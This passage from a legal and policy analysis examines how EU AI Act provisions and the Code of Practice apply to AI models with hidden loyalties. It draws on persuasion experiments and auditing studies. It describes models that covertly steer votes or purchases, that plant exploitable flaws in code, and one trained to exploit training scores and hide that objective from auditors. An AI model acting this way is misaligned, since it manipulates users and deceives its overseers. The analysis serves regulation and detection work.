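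Because the researchers assigned both the interface and the sponsored books at random, the difference between the groups estimates how many people took a decision they would not otherwise have taken. For the concealed chatbot, the estimate is about 18 in every 100 participants compared with the search page, and about 14 compared with a chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally. The experiment cannot identify which individuals were affected, but the consumer-law approach does not require this. The figures may not apply to choices that people care about more, since many readers would be happy with any of several books.

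The experiment also provides evidence on harm, which is a separate question from distortion. Participants could give up their book for one dollar, and those the chatbot had steered kept it about as often as everyone else. After the researchers told them which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by only about 5 percentage points in the groups the chatbot had tried to persuade. A company could argue from this that most of the steered customers were content. Their satisfaction is relevant to whether the decision harmed them, but people can be satisfied with a decision they made under a false impression.

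### Experiments with open persuasion

The largest experiments tested models arguing for an assigned position, which is different from hiding a slant in ordinary help. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models instructed to persuade them. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The average condition moved them 9.4 points relative to a control group, and the researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move them 15.9 points. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained.

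Models persuaded best when they packed their messages with factual claims, but they also became less accurate. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point, which weakens the common assumption that a loyal model would be dangerous mainly because it knows its user. The researchers also doubt that people outside a paid survey would sit through long political conversations, so the figures are limited evidence about elections.

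Before the 2024 presidential election, Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary by Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai. The researchers later ran similar experiments around the elections in Canada and Poland. The commentary calls the effects striking. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* reports that about a third of the shift in opinion persisted when the researchers contacted participants again weeks later. According to Nature Asia (2025), participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so it is unclear whether the effects would recur in a real campaign.

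A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with skilled persuaders across 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Elite competitive debaters moved participants' agreement by 8.3 points, and AI moved it 4.6 points further. AI was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children. Its advantage came from how much information it could supply. When the AI was limited to messages of human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it.

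These results probably overstate what a hidden loyalty can do in one conversation. A model's loyalty is easy to notice when it floods the user with arguments for one party, and in the book experiment concealment reduced the chatbot's success by a third. On the other hand, nobody in these experiments used the same assistant for months, as people do in ordinary life.

### Whether secrecy has to cause the changed decision

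A company might accept that its assistant changed users' decisions but argue that the secrecy made no difference. Some evidence supports this. Salvi and colleagues tested a chatbot that carried a warning and labelled its sponsored books, and 55.5% of participants still chose one, which was not significantly below the 61.2% without labels. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT, which tried to correct an economic misconception they held. A prior warning that the model was biased against the participant's party reduced the change in belief by 28%, so most of the effect remained.

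The argument is wrong about what has to cause the decision. Article 5(1)(a) requires the deceptive technique to cause it, and for most hidden loyalties that technique is the slanted answer, not the silence about the principal. An authority therefore has to compare the slanted answer with the answer the user would have received without the loyalty. It does not have to show that disclosure would have protected the user. The experiments are more relevant to remedies, because they suggest that a notice about the principal may do little to stop the distortion.

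That comparison is difficult because an assistant without a planted loyalty is not necessarily neutral. In October 2025, shortly before the Dutch general election, the Dutch data protection authority published a study of the voting advice that chatbots give. *OpenAI, xAI, Mistral get a shot across the bows* (Bertuzzi, 2025) describes the advice as distorted and reports that the authority shared its findings with the European Commission. Bertuzzi saw possible legal exposure for the three companies under the rules for general-purpose models, not under the manipulation ban. Nobody has shown that any company intended the distortion.

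A lack of intent does not rule out distortion under Article 5(1)(a), since an effect is enough for that element, but it lets the companies argue that the exception for merely incidental behaviour applies. The Dutch study also matters for investigating a planted loyalty, because if the ordinary version of a model already favours some parties, the loyalty accounts only for the difference between that version and the loyal one. Fisher and colleagues had this problem even in a controlled experiment, where their neutral model unexpectedly moved participants towards liberal positions on some topics. An authority with access to versions of the model from before and after the suspect training could test both on the same questions. Without that access, it would have to infer the difference by comparing the model with competitors' models.

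The European Commission asks only for a plausible causal link, even if other factors contributed to the harm. It excludes harms caused by external factors that the provider or deployer could neither control nor reasonably foresee. It also says that a system's opacity may affect the conclusion on causation, but not in whose favour. A company should not benefit from having kept no record of how it trained its model.

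### Which harms are significant

Consumer law has no threshold of significant harm, so a practice can be unlawful there and still fall outside Article 5. The European Commission lists physical, psychological, financial and economic harm as the main types. In assessing whether a harm is significant, it considers the following factors:

- how severe the harm is, including when several types of harm combine
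- the context and any cumulative effects
- how many people it affects and how intensely
- whether those people are vulnerable
- how long it lasts and whether it is reversible

*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) predicts that significant harm will be difficult to prove with chatbots. It notes that the European Parliament's draft of the Act mentioned harms that accumulate over time, and that Recital 29 of the final text keeps this idea. A user who follows an assistant's slanted financial advice for three years could rely on that recital, even if each piece of advice cost the user little.

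*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) goes further and argues that accurate but misleading output is highly likely to escape the ban. Its concern about the harm threshold is justified, because a subtle slant will often do each user little harm. But it wrongly treats the ban as limited to intentional, subliminal manipulation. True but misleading answers can breach Article 5 if the stakes are high enough.

### A worked example with invented numbers

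An election is the clearest test of whether many small effects can add up to significant harm. In an invented example, ten million people vote, and a platform's chatbot quietly favours one party, raising the chance that an undecided user votes for it by 3 percentage points. The 3-point effect is set well below the 9.4 points in the 2025 British experiments because those measured agreement with policy statements, and votes are probably harder to move.

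| Step | Invented assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Voters who ask the chatbot about the election | 30% of 10 million | 3,000,000 |
| Those who are undecided | 20% | 600,000 |
| Votes gained by the favoured party | 3 percentage points | 18,000 |
| Change in its lead, if all the votes come from its main rival | Two votes of lead for each switch | 36,000, or 0.36% of all votes |

The slant leaves up to 600,000 people less well informed, but 97 in 100 of them vote as they would have anyway. If their conversations took place a month before the vote and only 36% to 42% of the effect lasted, the gain would fall to about 6,500 to 7,600 votes. Repeated conversations could keep it higher.

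Whether 18,000 votes matter depends on how close the election is. Suppose polls suggest that the favoured party could finish anywhere from 5 points ahead to 5 points behind, with every result equally likely. The slant then changes the winner only if the party would otherwise have lost by less than 0.36 points, which has a 3.6% chance of happening. If the range is only 1 point either way, the chance rises to 18%. An authority could hardly call a changed result "reasonably likely" in the first case, and that description would be contestable even in the second.

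If the harm is instead that 600,000 voters based their choice on covertly slanted advice, it does not matter how close the election is. This harm is nearly certain once the chatbot is in use. The legal question is whether Article 5 recognises it.

### Whether a manipulated election is a significant harm

The best argument that distorting an election causes significant harm starts with the wording of Article 5(1)(a). It covers significant harm to "a group of persons" as well as to the individual user, so a court need not find one voter who suffered greatly. Protecting democracy is among the Act's stated aims. The European Commission accepts that the harms covered may combine with broader harms to society, and it tells authorities to consider systemic and indirect effects. It also calls elections a sensitive context, where it considers serious harm likely. Scale and reversibility support the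 argument too, because a wrongly decided election affects a whole population for years and voters cannot easily undo it. *Artificial intelligence and democracy* (2025) argues that the electoral risks of AI can be intolerable within the meaning of Article 5, particularly where they result in the manipulation of citizens, though it does not work through the harm requirement.

The best argument against finding significant harm is that the Commission mentions harm to society only as something that compounds the other types. In its view, the effects on individuals should always be material and significant. A voter who switches parties after reading a slanted answer has usually lost no money and suffered no injury. If each voter must suffer a material effect, having 600,000 such voters does not meet the test. The recital about accumulation concerns harm that builds up over time, not trivial effects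 added together across different people. The Future of Privacy Forum observes that profiling people for political targeting could significantly affect them, in the sense of data protection law, without causing significant harm. It also explains that Parliament added groups to the ban to prevent discriminatory effects, which is a narrower aim than protecting the electorate.

The structure of EU law also supports this side. Annex III of the AI Act lists systems intended to influence elections or voting behaviour as high-risk, so legislators chose to regulate them rather than ban them all. Unlike Article 5 of the AI Act, the DSA expressly names negative effects on electoral processes among the risks that the largest platforms must assess. Lawful and prohibited influence would also be hard to separate, because plenty of lawful influence changes votes. Fisher and colleagues cite an estimate that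 the arrival of Fox News in 1996 persuaded between 3% and 8% of its viewers to vote Republican.

Some of these objections are weaker than they look. The Commission confirms that a high-risk system can also be prohibited if it meets every condition of a ban. The comparison with a television channel is weak because viewers can recognise a channel's politics and switch to another. Losing an election is not a legal harm, because no party has a right to win, but a voter who is misled about the source of their advice is wronged whatever the result.

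The main obstacle is still the requirement of a material effect on each individual, which comes from non-binding guidelines, not from the Act. A court could reasonably hold that a large covert campaign caused significant harm to the electorate as a group if it put the result of a close election in doubt. Given the Commission's insistence on narrow interpretation, a court is much less likely to find such harm if a slant moved a few thousand votes in an election nobody expected to be close. An authority would have a stronger case if the chatbot also harmed identifiable people, for example by inciting violence against a minority to help the party it secretly favours.

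### The four cases

In the election case, if the authority can prove the owner's order to nudge undecided voters, it has proved the objective of distorting behaviour and would not have to count the voters who changed their minds. The experiments make it plausible that some would do so. The dispute would then centre on harm. The company's best defence would be that no voter suffered a material loss and that the result was never in doubt. It could hardly claim that the effect was unforeseeable, because the effect was the purpose of the order.

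In the investor case, by contrast, the type of harm is recognised but its size is uncertain. The book experiment suggests that an assistant can steer a substantial share of choices without most users noticing. If the assistant steers choices between similar household products, each user might lose only a few euros. Even if a million users lost five million euros together, the Commission's requirement of a material individual effect would again be an obstacle. Consumer law would be the more natural remedy, because it doesn't require significant harm. If the assistant recommends a pension, a loan or a speculative investment, one user's loss could be significant on its own.

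When the user is choosing a supplier for a company, the loss may fall on the company. Article 5(1)(a) refers to "a person", whereas the ban on social scoring in point (c) refers to "natural persons". This difference gives some support for counting a company's loss. But the European Commission describes the manipulation ban as protecting natural persons. On that reading, the authority would have to show harm to people behind the company, such as an owner who loses savings or employees who lose their jobs. The same would apply to the rival supplier that lost the contract.

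In the software case, harm is the easiest element to prove. A foreign state that exploits the weaknesses could steal the savings of the customer's clients, interrupt medical care or destroy property. The clients qualify as "another person" even though they never used the model. If the provider knew about the loyalty, calling the attack an external factor would not help it, because the flaws exist to make the attack possible. If an outsider planted the loyalty, the provider could argue that it could not reasonably have foreseen the attack, and the authority would look at what the provider had done to secure and test its model.

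It is less clear that a customer who unknowingly ships weakened software has made a distorted decision. Arguably it has, because its engineers would not have accepted the code or released the product had they known of the flaw. An informed decision requires knowledge of the risks, and the most important one was hidden from them. Consumer law treats the concealment of an important fact about a product in a similar way. On the other hand, the customer was following its existing plan to release working software, and nobody influenced its preferences or judgment. If a concealed defect were enough, the ban would cover every AI product that its provider knows is faulty.

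The argument for distortion is stronger when the model also influences the decision, for instance by assuring the engineers that the code is secure or advising them to skip a review. An average engineer might be expected to check the code anyway, but Srivastav and colleagues describe a habit of leaving checks to the assistant, which makes that less certain. If the model delivers flawed code without comment, a court that read the ban narrowly would probably find no distorted decision, however serious the harm.

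A dormant loyalty only has to be likely to distort decisions and cause significant harm, but the authority cannot judge that without knowing what the loyalty is for. A loyalty that would push users towards ruinous investments whenever they mention retirement could meet both conditions before anyone has followed the model's advice. A loyalty that would make the model praise the employee's favourite football club could not meet them, even if it activated every day.

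The company's ignorance matters more here than it did for the technique. The European Commission considers it particularly relevant whether the provider could reasonably have foreseen significant harm and whether it took appropriate measures against it. A company that restricted who could alter its training data, reviewed changes and tested the model before release could argue that it could not have foreseen a loyalty that a skilled employee hid from these safeguards. That defence would be much weaker for a company that let one employee change a model without review, and it would fail if the company kept selling the model after being told about the loyalty.

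## What a general-purpose model's documentation must disclose

A hidden loyalty that causes no significant harm falls outside the manipulation ban, but it may still make the model's documentation false. Article 53 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document what each model is for and how they trained it, even if the model has never deceived, steered or harmed anyone.

Article 53(1)(a) requires the provider to keep technical documentation for national authorities and for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Annex XI lists the minimum content of that documentation. Point (b) requires the provider to give information to downstream providers, meaning companies that build the model into their own AI systems, and Annex XII lists the minimum content of that information. Points (c) and (d) require a copyright policy and a public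 summary of the training content, neither of which covers the developer's aims.

### The items that a loyalty would falsify

The first item Annex XI requires is the tasks "the model is intended to perform". Suppose a developer secretly wants its model to promote an investor's products but lists only translation, programming and research. The developer has left out something it wants the model to do. It could reply that promoting the investor is a way of performing the listed tasks, not a separate task. That argument is plausible if the model slightly favours the investor when comparing suppliers, but less so if its owner has instructed it to win votes.

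The documentation must also cover the training methods, the key design choices "including the rationale and assumptions made", and what the model "is designed to optimise for". A developer might describe the optimisation accurately and still conceal the loyalty, because training, in the technical sense, optimises a mathematical measure, such as how well the model predicts the next word or how highly people rate its answers. It is harder to state the rationale accurately without disclosing the loyalty, because if part of the training exists to benefit the principal, any other explanation for that part is false.

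The Act does not define a "key" design choice, but the sensible test is how much the choice changes the model's behaviour towards users, however little computing power it took. A broad loyalty would meet that test, while one that only made the model praise a football club in response to a password would not. The test weakens the developer's best argument, which is that a small adjustment to a very large model is not a key choice. The argument is weaker still for the most advanced models, because Annex XI also requires their providers to describe, where applicable, adaptations "including alignment and fine-tuning", the later training that shapes a model's behaviour.

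Annex XI also covers where the training data came from, how the provider obtained and selected it, and how the provider looked for unsuitable sources and identifiable biases. If the developer chose or produced some data to favour the principal, a description that omits that data is incomplete.

### The Code of Practice and its form

Providers can use the voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted in 2025, to show that they meet these duties. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which concerns only the most advanced models. The Commission lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it documents its models properly. Meta, DeepSeek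 and Alibaba are not on the list. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reported Meta's refusal in 2025.

Signing the Code has limited legal effect. Article 53(4) allows providers to rely on the Code until a European harmonised standard exists. Complying with such a standard would create a presumption that the provider meets its duties, but complying with the Code does not. The July 2026 amendments (Council of the EU, 2026) confirm this and remove the Commission's power to give a code general validity throughout the Union. A signatory that conceals a loyalty therefore cannot use its signature as a defence, and a provider that refuses to sign must still document every applicable item in the annexes.

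*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) includes the *Model Documentation Form*, in which signatories can compile the required information. The form's field for intended uses covers only uses specified in the provider's own terms, sales materials and documentation, and a provider may list prohibited uses instead. A provider could therefore complete this field truthfully without mentioning a loyalty. Annex XI does not limit disclosure to uses specified in those materials, so the same answer could satisfy the form and still fall short of the Act.

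Two other fields are harder to complete honestly. In the first, the provider describes the main stages of training, the key design choices and what the model is designed to optimise for, in a recommended 400 words. The sample answer describes a model trained on human preferences "to align the model with human values and make it more useful". A developer that copied this sentence would mislead readers if it had also trained the model to serve its investor. In the second, "Decision rationale", the provider explains how and why it made its key training choices, including any known loyalty that counts as one.

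| Information required | What a known loyalty could make false or incomplete | Who receives the form's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Intended tasks or uses | The list of tasks under Annex XI, though possibly not the form's list of declared uses | Authorities on request; downstream providers |
| Training methods and optimisation | Any statement that the training serves only users | Authorities on request |
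| Reasons for key design choices | The explanation for the training that favours the principal | Authorities on request |
| Origin and curation of data | A description that omits data chosen to favour the principal | Authorities on request; downstream providers |
| Measures against bias | Any claim that the developer tried to remove a bias it wanted | Authorities on request |

### Whether leaving out a known loyalty is a breach without harm

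A provider arguably breaches the AI Act if it knowingly trains a general-purpose model to favour somebody and leaves this out of the documentation. The documentation must contain at least the Annex XI information, which includes the reasons for key design choices. The omission would therefore make it incomplete from the day the model reaches the market, even if the loyalty has not yet affected an answer.

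A model may be placed on the market before its public release. The European Commission's *General FAQ* treats a model as placed on the market if the company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the Union. This partly answers the question about internal use that Pistillo left open, although the Commission's interpretation does not bind the courts.

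Annex XI requires information "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model". This lets the provider of a small model write less, but it does not let any provider give a false reason for a design choice. Documentation that omits the real reason lacks required information, whether or not anyone has requested it, even though Article 53 never expressly requires documentation to be true. Inaccurate answers to official requests can lead to separate fines, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes. That rule is still useful if documentation must give the real reasons, because companies also answer questions that the documentation doesn't cover.

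A company cannot use confidentiality as a reason to leave the loyalty out of its documentation for the authorities, because Article 53(7) already requires them to protect trade secrets. It might object more seriously that the law is making it record evidence against itself, but Annex XI requires facts about training, not an admission that the training was illegal. If the loyalty is lawful, the company gives up only secrecy by recording it.

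False documentation may go unread, because authorities see it only if they request it, and under the Code they may request only the items strictly necessary for their task. Article 54 also generally requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative in the Union, who must verify that the provider has drawn up the documentation and keep a copy for ten years. A representative with reason to think that the provider is breaching its obligations must resign and tell the AI Office why.

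### What companies that build on the model must learn

Downstream providers are entitled to less detail than the authorities are. Annex XII covers the model's tasks and training data, but not the reasons for design choices or what the model is designed to optimise for. A developer could therefore complete most of Annex XII accurately while hiding a loyalty from the providers whose customers will encounter it.

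The list is only a minimum. Article 53(1)(b) also requires information that gives downstream providers "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and enables them to meet their own obligations. One of those obligations is not to market a system that Article 5 prohibits, and a company that sells an assistant cannot judge that risk if the model's developer has concealed a slant. A tendency to favour one supplier is also a limitation of any model that people use to compare suppliers. These points make a strong case for disclosure. The provision protects trade secrets, but the developer could disclose whom the model favours without revealing how it trained the model.

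In the software case, the customer has this right if it builds the coding model into its own product, because it is then a downstream provider. The developer must give it the information without being asked. If its engineers only use the model to write code, the customer is a deployer and has no claim under Article 53(1)(b).

According to PPC Land (2026), a downstream provider that suspects a breach can complain to the Commission through a dedicated channel. The complainant must identify itself, and the model's provider can gain access to the file to defend itself. A company that depends on that provider may therefore hesitate to complain.

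### When the company does not know about the loyalty

In the dormant case, the company's documentation omits the loyalty because only one employee knows about it. Article 53 does not mention knowledge or fault, so on a strict reading the omission is still a breach. That reading fits some required items better than others. The company's account of its design choices may be accurate, because the company never chose the loyalty. But its description of the training data is wrong if it leaves out data the employee added, whatever the company believed.

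Even so, the practical consequences for an honest company should be small. Article 101 lets the Commission fine model providers only for intentional or negligent infringements, so the outcome would again depend on how well the company controlled changes to its training.

Once the company found out about the loyalty, it would have to correct the authorities' documentation and tell downstream providers, even if the loyalty had never activated, because it must keep both sets of documentation up to date throughout the model's lifecycle. If it quietly removed the loyalty from its next model and kept selling the old one with the old documentation, it would be concealing a known defect.

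### Open-weight models

Article 53(2) exempts providers of some openly released models from documenting the model for authorities and informing downstream providers. The licence must allow anyone to access, use, modify and distribute the model, and the provider must publish the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), its architecture and information about its use. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, which are presumed to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

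The European Commission justifies the exemption partly by the transparency that open models provide. That reasoning works poorly for a hidden loyalty. Researchers can study a model much more closely with its published weights than through a chat window, but the weights do not directly show whom the developer wanted to favour. The developer of a smaller open model could therefore plant a loyalty without having to explain its training choices to the authorities. It would still have to publish a summary of the training content, but would not have to say why it chose that content.

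Two points could narrow this gap. First, many models described as open do not qualify for the exemption, because the Commission does not accept licences that forbid commercial use or require payment. Second, the Commission expects the published information about use to cover the model's limitations. A developer that hid a serious slant has therefore arguably not published what the exemption requires, and if so, the full documentation duties apply. This argument is weaker for a slight preference, which few people would call a limitation.

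### Small modifications of another company's model

A company that further trains another developer's model does not usually become the provider of a new general-purpose model. The Commission considers it one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training computation. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 10²⁵. A modification that used a thousandth of the original computation would fall below the threshold by a factor of more than 300.

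Suppose the company behind the assistant in the investor case licensed its model and added the slant itself with a small amount of training. The original developer's documentation is correct, because it describes the model as that developer made it. The assistant's company owes no documentation under Article 53, although the manipulation ban and consumer law still apply to its product. Yet if the original developer had added the same slant, the documentation would have to include it, because the Commission treats later training by the original developer, or on its behalf, as part of the same model's lifecycle, however small the change.

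The computation threshold is only the Commission's interpretation, and a court could look at the nature of the modification instead. The Commission describes the threshold as an indication of whether a change has significantly affected the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A hidden loyalty leaves generality and capabilities largely intact, but it might significantly change the systemic risk from one of the most advanced models. If a court accepted this, the company that modified the model would have to document only its changes and new training data, which is where the loyalty would be. Until then, companies can reasonably rely on the threshold, since the Commission says it will base its enforcement on its interpretation.

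### Whether a secret election purpose makes a system high-risk

The Act's high-risk category includes systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote (Annex III, point 8(b)). Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks throughout the system's life, examine their training data for harmful biases and keep technical documentation. In the election case, these duties would apply to the chatbot as well as to the model inside it.

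Article 3(12) defines a system's intended purpose by the provider's instructions, sales materials and statements, and technical documentation. If a platform advertises a general assistant and secretly orders it to favour a political party, none of these materials mentions elections. On this reading, the chatbot is not high-risk. Article 6(4) requires a written assessment only for systems that Annex III covers, so the platform does not have to justify that conclusion in writing.

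Other parts of the Act support this reading. The bans on manipulation and sexual deepfakes both cover more than declared purposes, and legislators left the election category unchanged when they added the deepfake ban in 2026. Tying the category to declared purposes also lets providers and authorities know before release which duties apply.

The counter-argument is that this rewards secrecy. A company that openly sells a persuasion tool to political parties takes on the high-risk duties, while one that hides the same purpose in a popular chatbot avoids them. Annex III refers to systems "intended to be used" for influencing elections and does not use the term "intended purpose", so a court could look for the provider's real intention. But Article 3(12) defines intended purpose in almost the same words, so it is hard to give the two phrases different meanings.

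The provider's technical documentation offers a better route, because it is one of the sources that Article 3(12) names. If Article 53 required the platform to record that it had trained its model to win votes, the platform could escape the election category only by breaching that duty, and a court might not let it benefit from the breach. But Article 3(12) concerns the AI system and Article 53 concerns the model, so the argument is strongest if the platform developed both. It fails if the platform licensed an ordinary model and put the slant into the chatbot's instructions, because the platform would then have no model documentation to falsify.

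Private sales material could also reveal the purpose. If the owner offered a party the chatbot's influence in a written pitch, the pitch is arguably a sales statement, even though the public never saw it. An order to the company's own staff is harder to fit into the definition because the company has not supplied it to anyone outside. Under the current wording, a secret internal order probably does not make the chatbot high-risk.

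If a court looked behind the declared purpose, the exceptions in Article 6(3) would be unlikely to help the platform. They cover systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they perform a narrow procedural task, and arguing with undecided voters is not one. The exceptions never apply to systems that profile people, so a chatbot that assessed each user's political leanings to persuade them would remain high-risk.

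The high-risk duties for Annex III systems do not apply until 2 December 2027, so they could not affect an election before then. According to the Council of the EU's text, the duties were postponed because of delays in preparing standards and setting up national authorities. Systems lawfully on the market before that date stay exempt unless their design changes significantly. A platform that added a loyalty to its chatbot in 2028 might lose this exemption, though it could argue that new training had left the design unchanged. A chatbot that breached the manipulation ban from the start should not be exempt, because it was never lawfully on the market.

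## Whether a hidden loyalty is a systemic risk that the provider must assess

Article 53 makes a provider record how it built its model and why. For the most advanced general-purpose models, Article 55 also makes the provider investigate what the model might do. This duty to investigate matters most for a loyalty that management does not know about and so cannot document.

### Which models carry the extra duties

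Article 55 applies to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model has systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning it matches or exceeds the most advanced general-purpose models. A model is presumed to have such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The experts who led the drafting of the Code of Practice's safety chapter named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples in 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*.

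A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting this condition or learning that it will. With its notification, it may argue that its model exceptionally presents no systemic risk because of the model's specific characteristics. A provider that made this argument while concealing a loyalty would withhold a characteristic that counts against the argument.

Planting a loyalty in a smaller model does not bring the model into this class, because a loyalty adds no capability. However, in Osborne Clarke's text of the Act, the Commission can also designate a model whose "impact" equals that of the most capable ones. A smaller model inside a very popular chatbot could in principle qualify. Until the Commission designates it, its provider has none of the extra duties, however dangerous the loyalty is.

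### What Article 55 requires

Article 55 gives the provider four duties. The provider must evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art protocols and tools, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. It must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, "including their sources". It must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay and protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

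None of these duties bans a particular kind of model. A provider could find that its model slightly favours somebody, conclude that the risk is acceptable and still comply, as long as the assessment is honest and defensible.

The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes one way to meet the four duties. Signatories to the chapter, including xAI, promise to identify and analyse systemic risks before release and to proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable. The chapter is the most detailed guide to what the AI Office is likely to expect, even for companies that did not sign it.

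### Whether a disposition can be a systemic risk

Article 3(65) defines a systemic risk as one that is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the Union market, either through the models' reach or through foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Finally, it must be able to spread at scale across the value chain. (The DSA uses the same term for certain societal harms from very large platforms, with no link to capabilities.)

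A provider could object that a loyalty is an inclination rather than a capability, and that someone could give the same loyalty to a small, outdated model. On this argument, the risk is not specific to advanced capabilities, so Article 55 does not require anyone to assess it.

Article 55 also requires providers to assess the sources of systemic risks, and a loyalty can be one of those even though, as the objection says, it is not a capability. The Code's chapter lists "propensities", or tendencies, among the possible sources. Its examples include misalignment with human intent, discriminatory bias and a tendency to use capabilities to manipulate or deceive. In the election case, the risk is that a chatbot misleads large numbers of voters. The loyalty contributes to that risk by making the model favour one side, and the model's skill at arguing contributes by making it effective at persuading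 voters.

The word "specific" still limits this reasoning. A model must be an able programmer to hide a weakness in software so well that a skilled reviewer misses it, so the danger in the software case grows with the model's capabilities. Recommending an investor's products takes much less ability, and that slant becomes dangerous mainly because many people use the assistant.

A 2025 study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre treats biases as a systemic risk once a model is widely used, even if its capabilities are not at the frontier. This would help bring a commercial slant within Article 55, but it is hard to reconcile with Article 3(65). Under that article, a risk can affect the market because of a model's reach, but it must still be linked to the model's capabilities. The study also concerns how to classify models, not what their providers must then assess.

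Recital 110 (ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 110 Systemic risks of general-purpose AI models*) supports a broader view. Its systemic risks include foreseeable negative effects on democratic processes and on public and economic security, and they increase with both capabilities and reach. The recital also highlights intentional misuse and unintended problems of control relating to alignment with human intent. An executive who orders a loyalty arguably misuses the model intentionally, and an employee who secretly plants one creates a control problem that the company did not intend. Recitals guide interpretation but cannot override a definition, so the argument for assessing a loyalty remains strongest where the danger comes from advanced capabilities.

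### How the Code's definitions apply

For signatories, the Code settles much of this dispute by naming four risks that they must always assess: harmful manipulation, loss of control, cyber offence, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The last has little to do with hidden loyalties.

The Code describes harmful manipulation as "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", aimed either at the public on a large scale or at people who make important decisions. The definition gives particular weight to cases where people "are unaware of or cannot reasonably detect such influence". This describes a hidden loyalty better than the manipulation ban in Article 5. The provider is assessing what could happen, so nobody has to show that a decision changed or that an individual suffered significant harm. The Code also defines deception as behaviour that systematically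 produces false beliefs, so answers that contain only true facts can count as deception.

The definition still has limits, since a slightly warmer tone towards one supplier is hardly a strategic distortion. Signatories must resolve doubts by considering how probable and severe the harm is. But a loyalty that activated only for finance ministers could qualify despite affecting very few people.

Loss of control means "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It is unclear which humans count. If a chief executive has secretly made a model obey him, a human can still direct it, so on a literal reading nobody has lost control. If an employee planted the loyalty, the company has lost some control without noticing, although the employee may have gained it.

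It makes more sense to ask whether the people responsible for overseeing the model can still direct it. The Code names deception and misalignment with human intent among the causes of loss of control, and a model that secretly obeys one person deceives everyone else who supervises it. A provider could reasonably dispute this reading. Even if it succeeded, signatories would still have to draw on a list of examples that includes "concentration of power" when they look for further risks. But the provider decides whether a risk found in that search is systemic, and in the scenario that most worries Forethought, the executive who wants loyal successors might control that decision.

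Cyber offence covers models that enable large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks. The definition mentions models that find weaknesses and help attackers exploit them. A coding model that creates such weaknesses helps attackers at least as much.

### What a provider that knows about the loyalty must do

A provider that knows about a loyalty does not need tests to detect it, so it cannot use poor tests as an excuse. Before release, signatories must give the AI Office a Model Report that describes the model's tendencies, how they trained it, how they intend it to behave, which principles take priority and what the system prompt contains. Unlike the Article 53 documentation, this report must be submitted without a request. A signatory that left out a serious loyalty would therefore mislead the AI Office.

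The signatory must also explain in detail why the risks are acceptable. It might be able to do so for a slight commercial preference, but not for an order to swing an election. In that case, it would have to remove the loyalty or keep the model off the market.

The Code offers a shortcut, including an exemption from outside evaluation, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one the provider has already assessed. The provider cannot use the shortcut if it knows of a difference between the models that could materially increase the risk, such as a dangerous loyalty added to the new version. A provider that does not know about the loyalty could take the shortcut in good faith, and the new version would then receive no outside evaluation.

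### What tests can find

A provider that does not know about a hidden loyalty depends on its tests to find it. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to exploit errors in the scoring system used in training and to conceal that objective. Four teams of auditors who had not been told the objective then investigated the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it. The result shows that skilled auditors can uncover a concealed objective, but four teams are too few to give a detection rate. The auditors also knew that there was probably something to find, and a company checking a routine release would not have that warning.

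In a larger follow-up study, Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 versions of an open model from Meta, four for each of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. An AI agent, running on one of Anthropic's smaller models, investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each investigation with ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, and the researchers counted a success if any guess was right.

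The agent succeeded in 35.5% of its investigations when it could only chat with the model. The best additional tool, which generated many varied prompts, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that examined the model's internal activity did worse than the best methods of questioning it. Average success across the tools ranged from 51.3% for the easiest group of models to 22.2% for the hardest.

Real audits could do better or worse than these figures. The researchers expect more capable agents to make better use of the tools. But ten guesses is a generous allowance, and training that deliberately instils one behaviour may leave clearer traces than a tendency that arose more gradually. Audits through ordinary access have also failed to pick out models with planted loyalties, according to *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*.

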